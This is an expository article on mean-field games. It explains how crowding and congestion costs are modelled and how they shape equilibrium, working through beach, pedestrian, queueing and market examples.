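# Crowding costs in mean-field games: how to model them and what they do to equilibrium

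## What a mean-field game is and what a crowd costs its members

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large population. Each member pursues its own interest and responds to the distribution of the whole population, but is too small to change that distribution alone. The members, or agents, may be households facing a common interest rate, electricity producers facing a common level of pollution, or pedestrians crossing a square. The name comes from physics, where a mean field replaces the individual effects of many particles with their average effect.

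In many mean-field games, agents affect one another by crowding. Each agent has a state, such as its position on a beach or the road it is driving on, and its cost rises as more agents share that state. The examples in *A variational mean field game of controls with free final time* (2026) include a crowd trying to leave quickly and tourists on foot in cities such as Venice.

A mean-field game can use either costs, which agents minimise, or payoffs, which agents maximise. A payoff is minus a cost, so a payoff of −3 is a cost of 3. The formulas that follow use costs, which suit crowds better.

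Theorists treat the population as a continuum, as if there were one agent for every point on a line, each with zero weight. An agent then needs to know only the density of the others, written m, which is the share of the population at each state at each time. (Along a street, m is a share per metre.) *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who tries to anticipate where the crowd will thicken and plans her way around it, but does not expect the crowd to change course because of her. That assumption would be poor with five people in the square but is nearly exact with ten thousand.

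### Two places and one crowd

A game with two places and a single decision is enough to show the mechanism. Place A, say a beach beside the town, costs nothing to reach, and place B, a beach a bus ride away, costs 1. Being at a place that holds a share m of the population costs a further 2m. This is the crowding cost, written g(m) in general, which is a cost for being at a state that rises with the density there. If a share a of the population goes to A, each person at A has a total cost of 2a and each person at B has a total cost of 1 + 2(1 − a).

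An equilibrium is a density that results when every agent responds optimally to that same density. The definition is circular, and the way into the circle is to guess. Suppose everyone expects the population to split evenly. Then A costs 1 and B costs 2, everyone prefers A, and the crowd that turns up is not the crowd that people expected. Suppose instead that everyone expects the whole town at A. Then A costs 2 while the empty beach at B costs only 1, so everyone takes the bus, and this guess fails too. A guess survives only if agents who believe it go on to produce it. As long as both places have visitors, that requires equal costs, because otherwise people at the dearer place would rather be at the other:

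2a = 1 + 2(1 − a), so a = 3/4.

Three quarters of the population go to A, one quarter goes to B, and everyone has a cost of 1.5. No other density in this game is an equilibrium. Guo and Laurière split the equilibrium test into two conditions, optimality and consistency. Optimality requires behaviour to be a best response to the density, and consistency requires the density to be the one that this behaviour generates. At a = 3/4, both beaches have the same cost, so any choice is a best response, and only consistency determines the split. The equilibrium therefore fixes how many people go to each beach but not which people.

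The same reasoning works for any number of places. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, considers a cost made of a fixed part V(x), which depends only on the place x, and a crowding part g(m(x)). At equilibrium there is one number λ such that

V(x) + g(m(x)) = λ wherever there are people, and V(x) + g(0) ≥ λ wherever there are none.

To find the density, one solves for m at each place in terms of λ, then chooses λ so that the shares add up to one. For the two beaches the shares are λ/2 and (λ − 1)/2, which sum to one when λ = 1.5. The inequality matters when a place costs too much to attract anybody. If the bus to B cost 3 instead of 1, the whole town would go to A at a cost of 2 each, because going to B would cost 3 even if it were empty.

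A mean-field game approximates a finite population by a continuum, and the error is easy to work out in this example. If N people each go to A with probability 3/4, and each person's own presence counts towards the crowd, someone who switches to always going to A saves 1/(4N) on average. With a hundred people that is 0.0025, compared with a cost of about 1.5. Cardaliaguet proves more generally that when the cost varies smoothly enough with the density, and enough players choose at random according to the mean-field equilibrium, no player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by doing something else. Guo and Laurière prove a version for games played over several periods, provided that the crowd affects agents' costs but not their movements, and that a deviating player's choices depend only on time and her own state. However, the equilibria of finite games do not always approach the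 mean-field equilibrium as the population grows, and Guo and Laurière point to published counterexamples.

### The cost nobody pays

A person who settles on beach A incurs a cost of 1.5 and makes the beach slightly worse for everyone already on it. She doesn't consider that harm when choosing, because it isn't part of her own cost. Economists call a cost that an agent's presence imposes on others, but that the agent does not bear, a negative externality.

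The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. *The Economics of Welfare* describes a person who, while providing a paid service, incidentally harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation. Pigou argues that self-interest leads people to shift their resources until the private return is the same in every use. Self-interest does not equalise the return to society, and where the two returns differ, the total falls short of what it could be. In the same way, beach-goers redistribute themselves until their private costs are equal at 1.5, although moving some of them from A to B would lower the average cost. Pigou's chapter is about harm to outsiders, whereas the people in a crowd both cause the harm and suffer it, which makes the waste harder to notice because nobody is visibly anyone else's victim.

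### From road traffic to games over time

John Wardrop, a British traffic researcher, stated the equal-cost condition for roads in 1952. Drivers spread over the routes until every route in use takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker. The two beaches correspond to two such routes.

In Robert Rosenthal's congestion games, from 1973, a finite number of players each pick a set of resources, such as the stretches of road that make up a journey. For each resource, a player incurs a cost that depends on how many players are using it. The *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) states Rosenthal's theorem as "Every congestion game is a potential game". In a potential game, a single function of all the players' choices falls whenever one player switches to lower their own cost. With finitely many choices, the function cannot fall forever, so players who keep making such switches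 reach an equilibrium.

In the same year, David Schmeidler replaced the finite population with a continuum of players. Robert Aumann had already done this for markets. Schmeidler extended the idea to games in general and proved that an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. His examples included elections and drivers choosing among several roads.

All of these games end after one choice. Someone who arrives at a beach at ten and cares how full it will be at noon is instead playing a game over time, against a crowd that is also planning ahead. Boyan Jovanovic and Rosenthal studied dynamic games with a continuum of anonymous players in 1988, but the theory in its present form dates from around 2006, when two groups developed it independently. One group was the French mathematicians Lasry and Lions. Their article *Mean field games* (2007) models players with limited information who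 each choose the best strategy given aggregate facts that result from everyone's actions, and it expresses this as a new type of differential equation. The article grew out of lectures Lions gave in Kyoto in November 2006, and many later authors take the name from it.

The other group came from control engineering and was motivated partly by problems such as power control in wireless networks. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, look for a "mass effect" and a set of individual strategies such that each strategy is optimal against the mass effect and the strategies jointly produce it. This is the guessing procedure from the two-beach example, except that the guess is now the crowd's whole path through time.

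### The two coupled equations

*Lecture notes on Variational Mean Field Games* (Santambrogio, 2020) gives the simplest continuous version. An agent starts at a given point and chooses a path x(t) up to a final time T. At each instant it incurs a cost of ½|x′(t)|² for moving, where x′(t) is its velocity, and a cost of V(x) + g(m) for being where it is. Doubling its speed quadruples the movement cost per second. At time T it incurs a final cost Ψ(x(T)) based on where it ends up. For a crowd leaving a stadium, Ψ would be large for anyone still far from the gates.

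Suppose that the agent has a guess about the density at every place for the whole period. Its costs then depend only on place and time, and what is left is a route-planning problem for one person. The value function u(t, x) is the lowest cost the agent can still achieve from place x at time t, taking the crowd's future as given. At equilibrium u and m satisfy

−∂u/∂t + ½|∇u|² = V(x) + g(m), with u(T, x) = Ψ(x),

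∂m/∂t − ∇·(m∇u) = 0, with m(0, x) = m₀(x).

The equation for u is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a standard tool for planning over time. The slope ∇u gives the direction in which the remaining cost rises fastest and how steeply it rises, so an agent gains by moving the opposite way. If the slope is 3, moving downhill at speed 3 lowers the remaining cost at a rate of 9 and adds effort cost at a rate of 4.5, for a net gain of 4.5, and no other speed does better. In general, the best velocity is −∇u and the best net gain is ½|∇u|². The function that gives this best gain for each slope is the Hamiltonian, H, and its formula depends on the cost of effort. The right-hand side is the cost per unit time of being at x, including crowding. The term −∂u/∂t is the rate at which the remaining cost at a fixed point falls over time. The equation sets this rate equal to the cost per unit time of being there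 minus the best net gain from moving.

The equation for u is solved backward from T, where u equals the terminal cost Ψ. The equation for m is solved forward from the starting density m₀. Agents at x move with velocity −∇u, and the term −∇·(m∇u) is the net rate at which they leave the neighbourhood of x. Setting the sum of ∂ₜm and this term to zero means that the density at a place changes only because agents move in or out, so the total population stays constant.

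Many models include random noise in each agent's movement. This adds the term −νΔu to the backward equation and −νΔm to the forward one, where ν measures the strength of the noise. The forward equation is then a Fokker–Planck equation, and its new term spreads the density from crowded places to sparse ones. The new term in the backward equation averages the remaining cost over nearby positions, because an agent cannot be sure exactly where it will be.

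We can't solve either equation before the other. As *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2015) explains, working out the agents' best strategies requires knowing how the density evolves, which in turn depends on those strategies. We also can't step both equations forward from time zero, because we don't know u at time zero. We can instead guess a path for the density, solve backward for u, solve forward for the resulting density, and compare it with the guess. Santambrogio's equilibrium condition is that the resulting densities coincide with the guessed ones.

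In an ordinary game over time, a player has to consider how the others will respond to each of his moves, so his strategy must cover every possible response. Santambrogio points out that nobody responds to a negligible agent, so without noise its strategy is just a path, and the dynamic game reduces to a one-shot game in which each agent chooses a path. This game has the same form as the beach example, except that agents choose routes through the day instead of beach A or B.

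This simple form requires all agents to face the same costs and move by the same rules, though Huang and colleagues allow several classes of agent with different dynamics. It also requires the jitter to be independent from one agent to the next. A common shock, such as a storm that drives everyone off the beach at once, makes the density random, so a single guessed path no longer describes the crowd's future.

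The most demanding assumption is that, in equilibrium, agents correctly anticipate their own future distribution at every place and moment. Cardaliaguet describes m as this anticipation. People going to the beach are unlikely to form it by solving a pair of coupled differential equations. *Learning in Mean Field Games* concludes that if a real population reaches such an equilibrium, its members have probably learned to do so.

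## Writing down the cost of being in a crowded place

The two-beach game used a crowding cost of 2m only to keep the arithmetic easy. A model of a real crowd needs a better reason for its formula, because the formula determines how far the crowd spreads and whether any place stays empty. Most models start from the additive cost V(x) + g(m(x)), where V(x) is the cost of being at x with nobody else around and g increases with the density m(x).

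Adding the two parts assumes that a given density is equally unpleasant everywhere. Benamou, Carlier and Santambrogio (2016), in *Variational Mean Field Games*, allow a more general cost g(x, m(x)), so the same density can bother people more in a reading room than on a station concourse. The additive form is easier to fit to data, because a modeller can estimate V from where people go when the place is nearly empty, and g from how that changes as it fills.

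Only differences in cost between places affect behaviour. Adding 10 to g everywhere makes everyone worse off by 10 but doesn't change where anyone goes, so a crowding cost may be negative at some densities without causing problems.

### Linear, power and logarithmic costs

The linear cost is g(m) = γm, where the coefficient γ sets how much people mind a crowd. The cost is zero at an empty place, and each unit of density adds γ to it. This form is a sensible default when little is known about the crowd, since any smooth g is nearly linear over a narrow range of densities.

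A power cost γmᵖ with p greater than 1 is small at low density and rises steeply as density grows. Doubling the density multiplies the cost by 2ᵖ. It suits places with a comfortable capacity, such as a corridor that feels much the same with five people as with ten but becomes miserable with eighty. Benamou and colleagues show that as p tends to infinity, mᵖ becomes an upper limit on the density.

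The logarithmic cost γ log m grows more slowly as the density m rises, and each doubling of m adds about 0.69γ. As m approaches zero, the cost falls without limit, so an empty place would be infinitely attractive.

The table gives the three costs for γ = 1 and p = 4. An even spread over a beach of length 1 gives a density of 1.

| Density m | Linear, m | Power, m⁴ | Logarithmic, log m |
|---|---|---|---|
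| 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 1.39 |

One way to choose a crowding cost is to ask how far people would walk to halve the density around them. If the cost is linear in density, someone at density 4 would walk four times as far as someone at density 1. If it is logarithmic, both would walk the same distance. If it grows as the fourth power, the person at density 4 would walk 256 times as far, so it is risky to pick a high power without data on how people behave in dense crowds.

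### Towels on a beach

The standard example in this field is a beach where everyone has to choose a spot for a towel. *Stochastic Graphon Games* (2019) traces it to Lions's lectures at the Collège de France. In the version in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, people want to be near the ice-cream stall but away from the crowd. Lions explains in a press release on Mynewsdesk that the model is meant to predict where all the towels end up, not to teach people where to put them, which they already know.

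Let the beach run from 0, the entrance, to 1. A person who settles at x pays kx + g(m(x)), where k is the cost of walking the whole length. With g(m) = m, the equal-cost condition gives

m(x) = max(λ − kx, 0),

where λ, the cost that everyone pays, takes whatever value makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose k = 1 and people use the whole beach. The area under λ − x between 0 and 1 is λ − 1/2, so λ = 3/2. The density falls from 1.5 at the entrance to 0.5 at the far end, and everyone's total cost is 1.5. At the entrance, all of this cost comes from crowding, while at the far end 1 comes from the walk and 0.5 from crowding.

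The same calculation with k = 8 gives λ = 5 and a density of −3 at the far end, which is impossible. The crowd must therefore stop where the density reaches zero, at x = λ/8. The density now forms a triangle of height λ and base λ/8. Its area, λ²/16, must equal 1, so λ = 4 and the crowd stops at 1/2. The other half of the beach is empty because going there would increase a person's cost. At 0.6, for example, she would avoid all crowding but have a cost of 4.8 instead of 4.

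For k up to 2, the density at the far end is 1 − k/2, which falls to zero at k = 2. For larger k, the crowd occupies only a stretch of length √(2/k), so the cost of walking must quadruple to halve that length.

Guéant (2018), in *An introduction to mean field games and their applications*, solves a similar beach problem with a favourite spot at x = 0 and room on both sides. Written as a cost instead of a payoff, the objective of a person at x is x² + γm(x), and the unique equilibrium is m(x) = max(λ − x², 0)/γ. Since m must integrate to one, the crowd extends a distance (3γ/4)^(1/3) on each side of the favourite spot if the beach is long enough. The weight on crowding, γ, would therefore have to be eight times as large for the crowd to be twice as wide.

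At k = 8, changing g(m) from m to m² extends the crowd from 0.5 to about 0.66 and lowers the density at the entrance from 4 to about 2.3, because m² grows faster than m at high densities. With g(m) = log m, the equilibrium is m(x) = e^(λ − 8x), which is positive everywhere, and no stretch is empty for any other k either. The density at the entrance rises to about 8 because log m grows slowly at high densities.

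With the logarithmic cost, the far half of the beach holds about 1.8% of the population. Out of a thousand people, about eighteen would be there, and on average fewer than one would be on the last tenth of the beach. No part of the beach is empty in the model because it treats the population as a continuum, but a real beach could well have a deserted end under this cost. The logarithm is still unsuitable for predicting where the deserted part begins, because it gives no such boundary. It is useful mostly for convenience, since the formulas are simple and, unusually, the equilibrium in this game is also the arrangement with the lowest average cost. In games over time, random noise in people's movements also keeps every place from emptying, whatever the choice of g.

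### Density at a point and density nearby

All these costs are local, meaning that they depend on the density at the agent's exact position. A finite number of people has no such density. If 400 people lie on a beach 100 metres long, each is at a single point and the points in between are empty. Benamou and colleagues therefore start from a cost that depends on a player's own position and on the distribution of the other players. The local cost appears only as one possible limit of this cost as the number of players goes to infinity.

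A non-local cost uses an average over a neighbourhood instead. The modeller chooses a weighting function K, called a kernel, which is usually largest at distance zero and fades further out, and replaces m(x) by

∫ K(x − y) m(y) dy.

Benamou and colleagues call this the density that agents perceive. The simplest kernel takes the fraction of people within two metres on either side and divides it by the window's width of four metres. If that window contains 20 of the 400 people, the perceived density is 20/400 divided by 4, or 0.0125 per metre, which is a quarter above the 0.01 that an even spread would give.

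Averaging also makes the mathematics easier. If everyone shifts by a few centimetres, the average hardly changes, whereas the density at a point may change completely. Proofs that an equilibrium exists often require small changes in the crowd to produce small changes in the cost, and a smooth kernel guarantees this. Santambrogio points out another problem with local costs in games without noise. The distribution of the population determines the density only up to changes on sets of zero size, such as a single path. Redefining the density along one agent's route could therefore give that agent any total cost without changing the distribution. Averaging over a neighbourhood avoids this problem, as does using a density that noise has smoothed.

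Counting the people in a neighbourhood requires choosing how wide the neighbourhood should be, a choice the local cost avoids. The width should match the distance over which people disturb one another, perhaps a metre for bumping elbows and ten for loud music. A very narrow neighbourhood makes the count jump as individuals enter and leave, and one as wide as the beach can give everyone nearly the same count.

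At the end of the beach, half of the four-metre window lies beyond the sand, so the perceived density is about half the true one and the model draws too many people there. Dividing by the length of beach inside the window corrects this. Near a wall, a plain distance kernel overestimates density because it counts people on the other side. Whether the equilibrium is unique can also depend on the shape of the kernel.

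### Cells in place of points

Many computer models divide space into cells. In the crowd model of Guo and Laurière, an agent on a rectangular grid either stays put or steps to a neighbouring cell, and random noise may push it off course. Some cells are walls and some are targets. Written as a cost with adjustable weights, the charge for one time step in cell s is

w₁ × (length of the step) − w₂ × (1 if s is a target, otherwise 0) + w₃ × m(s),

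and the agent minimises the total over all steps. Here m(s) is simply the share of the population in the cell, so the question of what density at a point means doesn't arise. The cell itself has become the neighbourhood, whether or not its size has anything to do with how far people disturb each other.

Guo and Laurière also give a cost that depends on the share of agents who are in the same state and take the same action. This suits a crowd leaving a square with several exits, where people hinder those heading for the same exit but hardly affect the rest.

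When a grid approximates continuous space, the crowding cost has to account for the size of the cells and the length of the time steps. Carlini and Coscetti (2025), in *A semi-Lagrangian scheme for First-Order Mean Field Games based on monotone operators*, divide the share of agents in each cell by the cell's volume to recover the density, and multiply the crowding cost by the length of the time step. Otherwise, crowding would appear milder on a finer grid, and shorter time steps would count the cost of the same crowd more often.

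### What the cost stands for

A crowding cost can represent discomfort, lost time, a smaller share of a resource or a worse price, and each implies its own shape for g.

Discomfort is the least precisely defined of these costs. People rarely mind a few neighbours but strongly dislike being pressed together, which suggests a power cost with p above 1. Some places are also dull when nearly empty. A bar may be less pleasant with one customer than with twenty, in which case g falls before it rises, and a model with such a cost can have several equilibria.

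For waiting time, the shape of g depends on the queue. If everyone joins the queue at once and one person is served per minute, the average wait is about half a minute for each person present, and g is linear. If customers arrive at random throughout the day and one server handles ten an hour on average, the simplest queueing formula gives an average time in the system of 1/(10 − a) hours when a customers arrive per hour. This is 12 minutes at five arrivals an hour, an hour at nine, and two hours at nine and a half. The time becomes infinite as arrivals approach ten an hour, which no linear, power or logarithmic cost can reproduce.

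Waiting caused by crowding may belong in the dynamics rather than in g. In Guo and Laurière's traffic model, the number of drivers on a stretch of road determines how many time steps a newcomer must wait before moving on, and each driver's cost is the number of time steps until they arrive. Because the crowd changes how agents move, their approximation theorem for finite populations does not cover this model.

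A logarithmic crowding cost is justified when people split a resource. Suppose the people at place x share its yield R(x) equally, so each gets an amount proportional to R(x)/m(x). If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of that amount, the cost is −log R(x) + log m(x) plus a constant. This is the additive form, with V = −log R and g = log m. Without travel costs, the equilibrium distributes people in proportion to the yield, so a fishing ground with twice the fish gets twice the boats. If satisfaction is instead proportional to the amount, the equilibrium is the same, but the cost −R(x)/m(x) no longer separates into a term for the place and a term for the crowd.

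Crowding can act through prices, without any physical crowd. *Mean Field Production Output Control with Sticky Prices* (Wang and Huang, 2018) models a market with many firms, where each firm's state is its output q. The price p drifts towards β minus the average output of all firms, where β is the price buyers would pay if nobody produced anything. A firm's cost per unit of time is (c − p)q plus a charge for changing its output quickly, where c is the cost of making one unit. When a firm expands its output, it lowers the price slightly for all the others.

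With identical firms, the long-run price in this model is a weighted average of β and c. The cheaper it is for firms to adjust their output, the closer the price gets to c, and with nearly free adjustment the firms crowd the market until almost no profit is left. All firms face one price, which depends on average output, so the crowding term is not local. It is not additive either, because a fall in the price costs each firm in proportion to what it sells. A lower price does not give large producers a stronger reason to cut back than small ones, since making one unit less changes any firm's cost by the same amount, p − c. An additive term g(m(q)) would instead penalise a firm for producing the same amount as many others, a different and rather odd kind of competition.

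### Mistakes and their symptoms

Sign errors are easy to make when converting between payoffs and costs, since most learning software maximises rewards. *Bench-MFG* (2026), a set of test games for learning algorithms, includes a game with the sign deliberately reversed. Agents move along a beach with two bars, and their reward rises with the density around them. When this attraction is strong enough, the game has exactly two stationary equilibria, meaning distributions that no longer change over time, and in each the whole population is at one bar.

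The two-beach game behaves the same way if its crowding cost changes from 2m to −2m. With everyone at A, A costs −2 and B costs 1, so nobody leaves. With everyone at B, B costs −1 and A costs 0, so again nobody leaves. In a larger model, the wrong sign makes the population pile up in one place, often one that depends on the starting guess. High travel costs can also cause a pile-up, so the better test is to raise γ, which should spread the crowd out if the sign is right.

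A cost that is the same at every state doesn't change behaviour. For example, suppose all visitors to a beach pay a charge that depends on how crowded the beach is on average. In the backward equation, this charge raises the value function u by the same amount at every position, so the slope of u, which determines how agents move, stays the same. Multiplying the charge's coefficient by a hundred therefore raises everyone's cost but leaves the density unchanged. The charge affects behaviour only if people can avoid it, for instance by staying at home, so a model meant to study it has to include that option.

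Mistakes with units are harder to spot because the output looks plausible. For example, when k = 8, the crowd should fill half the beach. If the beach is one kilometre long and we measure it in metres, the walking cost correctly becomes 0.008 per metre, but an even spread has a density of 0.001 per metre instead of 1. If the crowding cost is still m, it is a thousand times too weak, and the model puts everyone in the first 16 metres.

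The same thing happens on a grid when the modeller uses shares instead of densities. Divide the beach into ten cells and charge each person 8x plus the share of people in their cell, where x is the cell's centre. The equilibrium puts 90% of people in the first cell and 10% in the second. With a hundred cells, everyone is in the first five, which cover 5% of the beach. A prediction that shrinks towards the entrance as the grid gets finer is a clear sign of this error. Dividing the shares by the cell width gives the right answer even with ten cells. The first five cells then hold 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4% of people, and nobody goes beyond the halfway point.

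The logarithmic cost avoids this mistake because log(m/1000) is log m minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from the cost doesn't change anyone's choices. For the other forms, it is safest to write the cost as γ(m/m̄)ᵖ, where m̄ is a reference density, such as the density if people were spread evenly. The ratio has no units, so γ has the same units as the cost of travel. It is the largest travel cost, in walking or money, that a person would accept to swap a spot at the reference density for an empty one.

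## Writing down the cost of moving through a crowd, and limits on density

A crowding cost g(m) is a cost for being somewhere with crowd density m, and it can make people who are only passing through move faster where the crowd is denser. Suppose that someone has to cross a crowded stretch of length 1. Per unit of time, moving at speed s costs her ½s² and the crowd costs her m. The crossing takes 1/s units of time, so its total cost is (½s² + m)/s, which is smallest when s = √(2m). That speed is about 1.4 at density 1 and 2.8 at density 4. She hurries because it shortens the time she spends in the crowd. That may be right for someone afraid of catching an infection, but in a packed station concourse people slow down.

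For agents to slow down in a crowd, the cost of moving must rise with the density they move through. This is congestion in the strict sense. Many authors also call an ordinary crowding cost "congestion", so it is worth checking which one a paper means.

### A cost that rises with speed and density

Lions introduced the standard model of this kind. In the version that Achdou and Porretta (2017), in *Mean Field Games with Congestion*, study, an agent moving at velocity w through density m has a movement cost per unit of time proportional to

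(m + μ)^γ |w|^(β/(β−1)).

The number β, which is above 1 and at most 2, sets how steeply the cost rises with speed. At β = 2 the cost grows with the square of the speed, and at β = 1.5 with the cube. The exponent γ sets how strongly density matters, and μ is a constant, positive or zero, that matters mainly where the crowd is thin. With the factor of proportionality (β − 1)/β, the Hamiltonian for a slope p of the value function is

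H = |p|^β / (β (m + μ)^α), where α = γ(β − 1).

The quadratic case, with β = 2 and μ = 0, shows where this comes from. The movement cost is then ½m^α|w|². At α = 1 and speed 1, it is 0.5 per unit of time at density 1 and 2 at density 4. An agent moving at velocity w lowers its remaining cost u at the rate −w·∇u, so its net gain is

−w·∇u − ½m^α|w|².

The derivative of the net gain with respect to w is −∇u − m^α w. Setting it to zero gives the best velocity, w = −∇u/m^α, and a maximum net gain of |∇u|²/(2m^α). Without congestion, an agent facing a slope of 3 moves at speed 3 for a net gain of 4.5. With α = 1 and density 4, the agent moves at speed 0.75 on the same slope, for a net gain of 1.125.

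The coupled equations keep their structure, with density now dividing the slope in both of them. Including noise of strength ν, the quadratic case is

−∂u/∂t − νΔu + |∇u|²/(2(m + μ)^α) = V(x) + g(m),

∂m/∂t − νΔm − ∇·(m∇u/(m + μ)^α) = 0.

The earlier games were separable, meaning that density and slope appeared in separate terms of the equations. Here the two are multiplied together, which makes the game non-separable and the mathematics considerably harder.

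The walker from the opening example behaves differently if a fixed charge of 1 per unit of time for arriving late replaces her crowding cost, and moving at speed s costs ½m^α s² per unit of time. The crossing then costs (½m^α s² + 1)/s, and her best speed is √2/m^(α/2). With α = 1, she walks at about 1.4 at density 1 and 0.7 at density 4.

This gives a rough way to choose α from data on walking speeds. If people walk half as fast when the density quadruples, α is about 1, and if they walk a quarter as fast, it is about 2. The number of people passing a point per unit of time is density times speed, here proportional to m^(1−α/2), so it rises with density when α is below 2 and falls when α is above 2, as in a traffic jam. In the quadratic case, 2 is also the largest α that satisfies Lions's condition for a unique equilibrium.

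This cost is zero for a person who stands still, however dense the crowd. *First-Order, Stationary Mean-Field Games with Congestion* (Evangelista, Ferreira and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a long-run game without noise in which agents have no preferred direction of travel. The crowding cost is the density m, and the location cost V(x) averages zero over a space of size 1. If V is below 1 everywhere, nobody moves in equilibrium and the density is 1 − V(x), the same density that equalizes costs in the game without congestion. Congestion affects an equilibrium only if people have a reason to move. A model of a campsite at night would therefore also need a crowding cost for density to affect where people sleep.

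The movement cost depends on the local density, so it has the same difficulties as other local costs. *Beyond separability* (2025) replaces m in the Hamiltonian with an average of m over nearby positions. This is arguably more realistic for pedestrians, since people a few steps ahead slow a walker down more than those at her exact position.

### When the space ahead is empty

With μ = 0, moving through an empty place costs nothing at any speed, and the walker's best speed, √2/m^(α/2), grows without limit as the density falls to zero. The Hamiltonian is undefined where the density is zero, because it divides by zero. Achdou and Porretta call this case singular congestion.

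A positive μ removes the problem by giving movement a cost even when nobody is around. With α = 1 and μ = 1, moving at speed 1 costs 0.5 per unit of time at density 0, 1 at density 1 and 2.5 at density 4. The formula is easier to interpret as

½(1 + m/μ)^α |w|²,

which differs from the original only by a constant factor. Walking alone then costs ½|w|², as in a model without congestion, and μ is a density. When α = 1, it is the density at which the crowd doubles the effort of walking.

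At high densities the two versions behave almost identically, so Achdou and Porretta treat both as congestion models. The singular version is attractive because it has one fewer parameter and because doubling the density multiplies the cost of movement by the same factor at every density. It can also be combined with an ordinary crowding cost, as in *Solving Mean-Field Games with Monotonicity Methods in Banach Spaces* (2025), which proves that equilibria exist for a singular term with a power cost.

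The singular case, μ = 0, causes difficulty where the density falls to zero. Achdou and Porretta require the value function to be flat wherever nobody is present. This makes sense because if moving is free, no empty position can be better than the one next to it. They also note that, even with noise, there is in general no proof that the density stays positive everywhere. Without noise, empty regions do occur. In the game of Evangelista and colleagues, the formula 1 − V(x) turns negative wherever V exceeds 1. For a real crowd μ should be positive, since walking across an empty square takes time and effort. Setting μ to zero is reasonable when the place is never close to empty.

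### Why there is usually no single function to minimise

The original two-beach game, with its crowding cost of 2m, is a potential game. Its equilibrium minimises one function of the share a at A:

a² + (1 − a) + (1 − a)².

The function's derivative is the cost at A minus the cost at B, so the function is lowest at a = 3/4, where the two costs are equal. Such a function turns the search for an equilibrium into a minimisation, for which there are good algorithms. Many games over time with a crowding cost g(m) also have such a function.

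Under strict congestion, there is usually no single function whose derivatives give the cost of every choice. If there were, an extra person choosing X would raise the cost of choosing Y by as much as an extra person choosing Y raises the cost of choosing X, because both effects would be the same second derivative. Suppose some people stand in a place while others walk through it at speed 1, with α = 1 and μ = 0. A walker's cost is ½m, where m is the density of everyone present, so each extra unit of standing people raises it by ½. Extra walkers don't raise the cost of standing, which is zero at any density. The two effects differ, so no single function can produce both costs.

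Achdou and Porretta make the general point that their equations for games over time are not the optimality conditions of a single control problem for the whole population, so they have to prove existence by other means.

As a partial exception, Evangelista and colleagues found a function whose minimisers are equilibria for long-run games without noise, when α is above 1 and at most β (their γ). It depends on the density and the slope of the value function, so it isn't a potential in the sense above, which would depend on what the population does. The method doesn't cover noise or α below 1, although they work around these limits in some special cases.

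### Moving between the nodes of a graph

Many crowds move between separate places, such as rooms, platforms or districts, instead of through continuous space. In *Existence and uniqueness result for mean field games with congestion effect*, Guéant (2011) models these places as the nodes of a graph, with links for the possible moves. A player at node i chooses a rate λ of moving to each neighbouring node j. If her rates add up to 2 per minute, for example, she leaves after half a minute on average. Higher rates cost more, and the cost can depend on how the whole population is distributed across the nodes.

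This lets the cost of a move depend on the crowd at both ends. Getting off a train is slow when the carriage is full, and slower still when the platform is full too. One simple choice is a cost of ½(m_i + m_j)λ² per unit of time, where m_i and m_j are the shares at the node she leaves and the node she enters. Moving from i to j lowers her remaining cost by u_i − u_j, so her net gain is

λ(u_i − u_j) − ½(m_i + m_j)λ².

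The best rate is (u_i − u_j)/(m_i + m_j) if u_i is larger than u_j, and zero otherwise. Suppose her room holds 10% of the population and moving next door would save her 0.4. If the next room also holds 10%, she leaves at a rate of 2 per minute. If it holds 30%, the rate falls to 1 per minute, and she takes a minute on average to leave instead of half a minute. Adding a constant to m_i + m_j serves the same purpose as μ, preventing infinite rates between empty rooms.

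With N nodes, the two partial differential equations become 2N ordinary ones: N backward equations for the remaining cost at each node, and N forward equations for the shares. In the example, the backward equation for node i is

−du_i/dt = V_i + g(m_i) − Σ (u_i − u_j)²/(2(m_i + m_j)),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j with a lower remaining cost. Guéant's existence result allows almost any dependence on the shares, including those at nodes that a move doesn't touch. That is useful for a station where passengers changing between platforms 1 and 2 share a staircase with those from platform 3.

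### A limit on density

A floor holds only so many people per square metre, but a power cost such as m⁴ penalizes high densities without ruling any out. One can instead require that the density never exceed a limit, usually 1 after a change of units. Researchers often call this hard congestion, and call a cost of moving through a crowd soft congestion.

If equilibrium is defined in the obvious way, with each person choosing the lowest-cost place that isn't over the limit, there may be no equilibrium at all. Suppose that beach A is free to reach, beach B has a cost of 1, and there is no crowding cost, but A has room for only 60% of the population. If everyone expects a 60–40 split, A is not over its limit, and one more person would make no difference because each is negligible. Everyone therefore goes to A. If everyone instead expects A to be over its limit, nobody goes there. In both cases,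 the actual crowd differs from the one people expected.

Santambrogio (2011), in *A Modest Proposal for MFG with Density Constraints*, identified the first half of this problem: an agent who takes the density as given can ignore the limit, so nothing makes the crowd respect it. Cardaliaguet, Mészáros and Santambrogio (2016), in *First Order Mean Field Games with Density Constraints*, describe both halves. Their repair is to add an unknown to the problem, a price p for being in a full place. The price is zero wherever there is room and may be positive where the limit binds. With a limit of 1, the conditions are

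p ≥ 0, m ≤ 1 and p(1 − m) = 0.

The price has been likened to a road toll. It also plays the same role as the pressure that stops an incompressible fluid from being squeezed.

On the two beaches, let p be the price at A. If A had room to spare, p would be zero, so A would cost less than B and everyone would go there, which contradicts A having room. So A must be full, with 60% of people there and 40% at B. Both beaches have visitors, so they must cost the same, which gives p = 1. If p were 0.9, everyone would want to be at A, and if it were 1.1, nobody would. At p = 1 people are indifferent, and consistency fixes the split, as in the original game.

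### The limit as a very steep crowding cost

The price also emerges from ordinary crowding costs of the form mᵏ as k grows. Below the density limit of 1, this cost tends to zero. At density 0.9, it falls from 0.35 for k = 10 to 0.005 for k = 50. Above the limit, it grows without bound, and at density 1.1 it rises from 2.6 for k = 10 to 117 for k = 50. Very close to 1, it can take any positive value. With k = 50, a density of 1.014 already costs 2. As k tends to infinity, therefore, the cost of being in a place that is exactly full is no longer determined by its density, and has to be found from the equal-cost condition.

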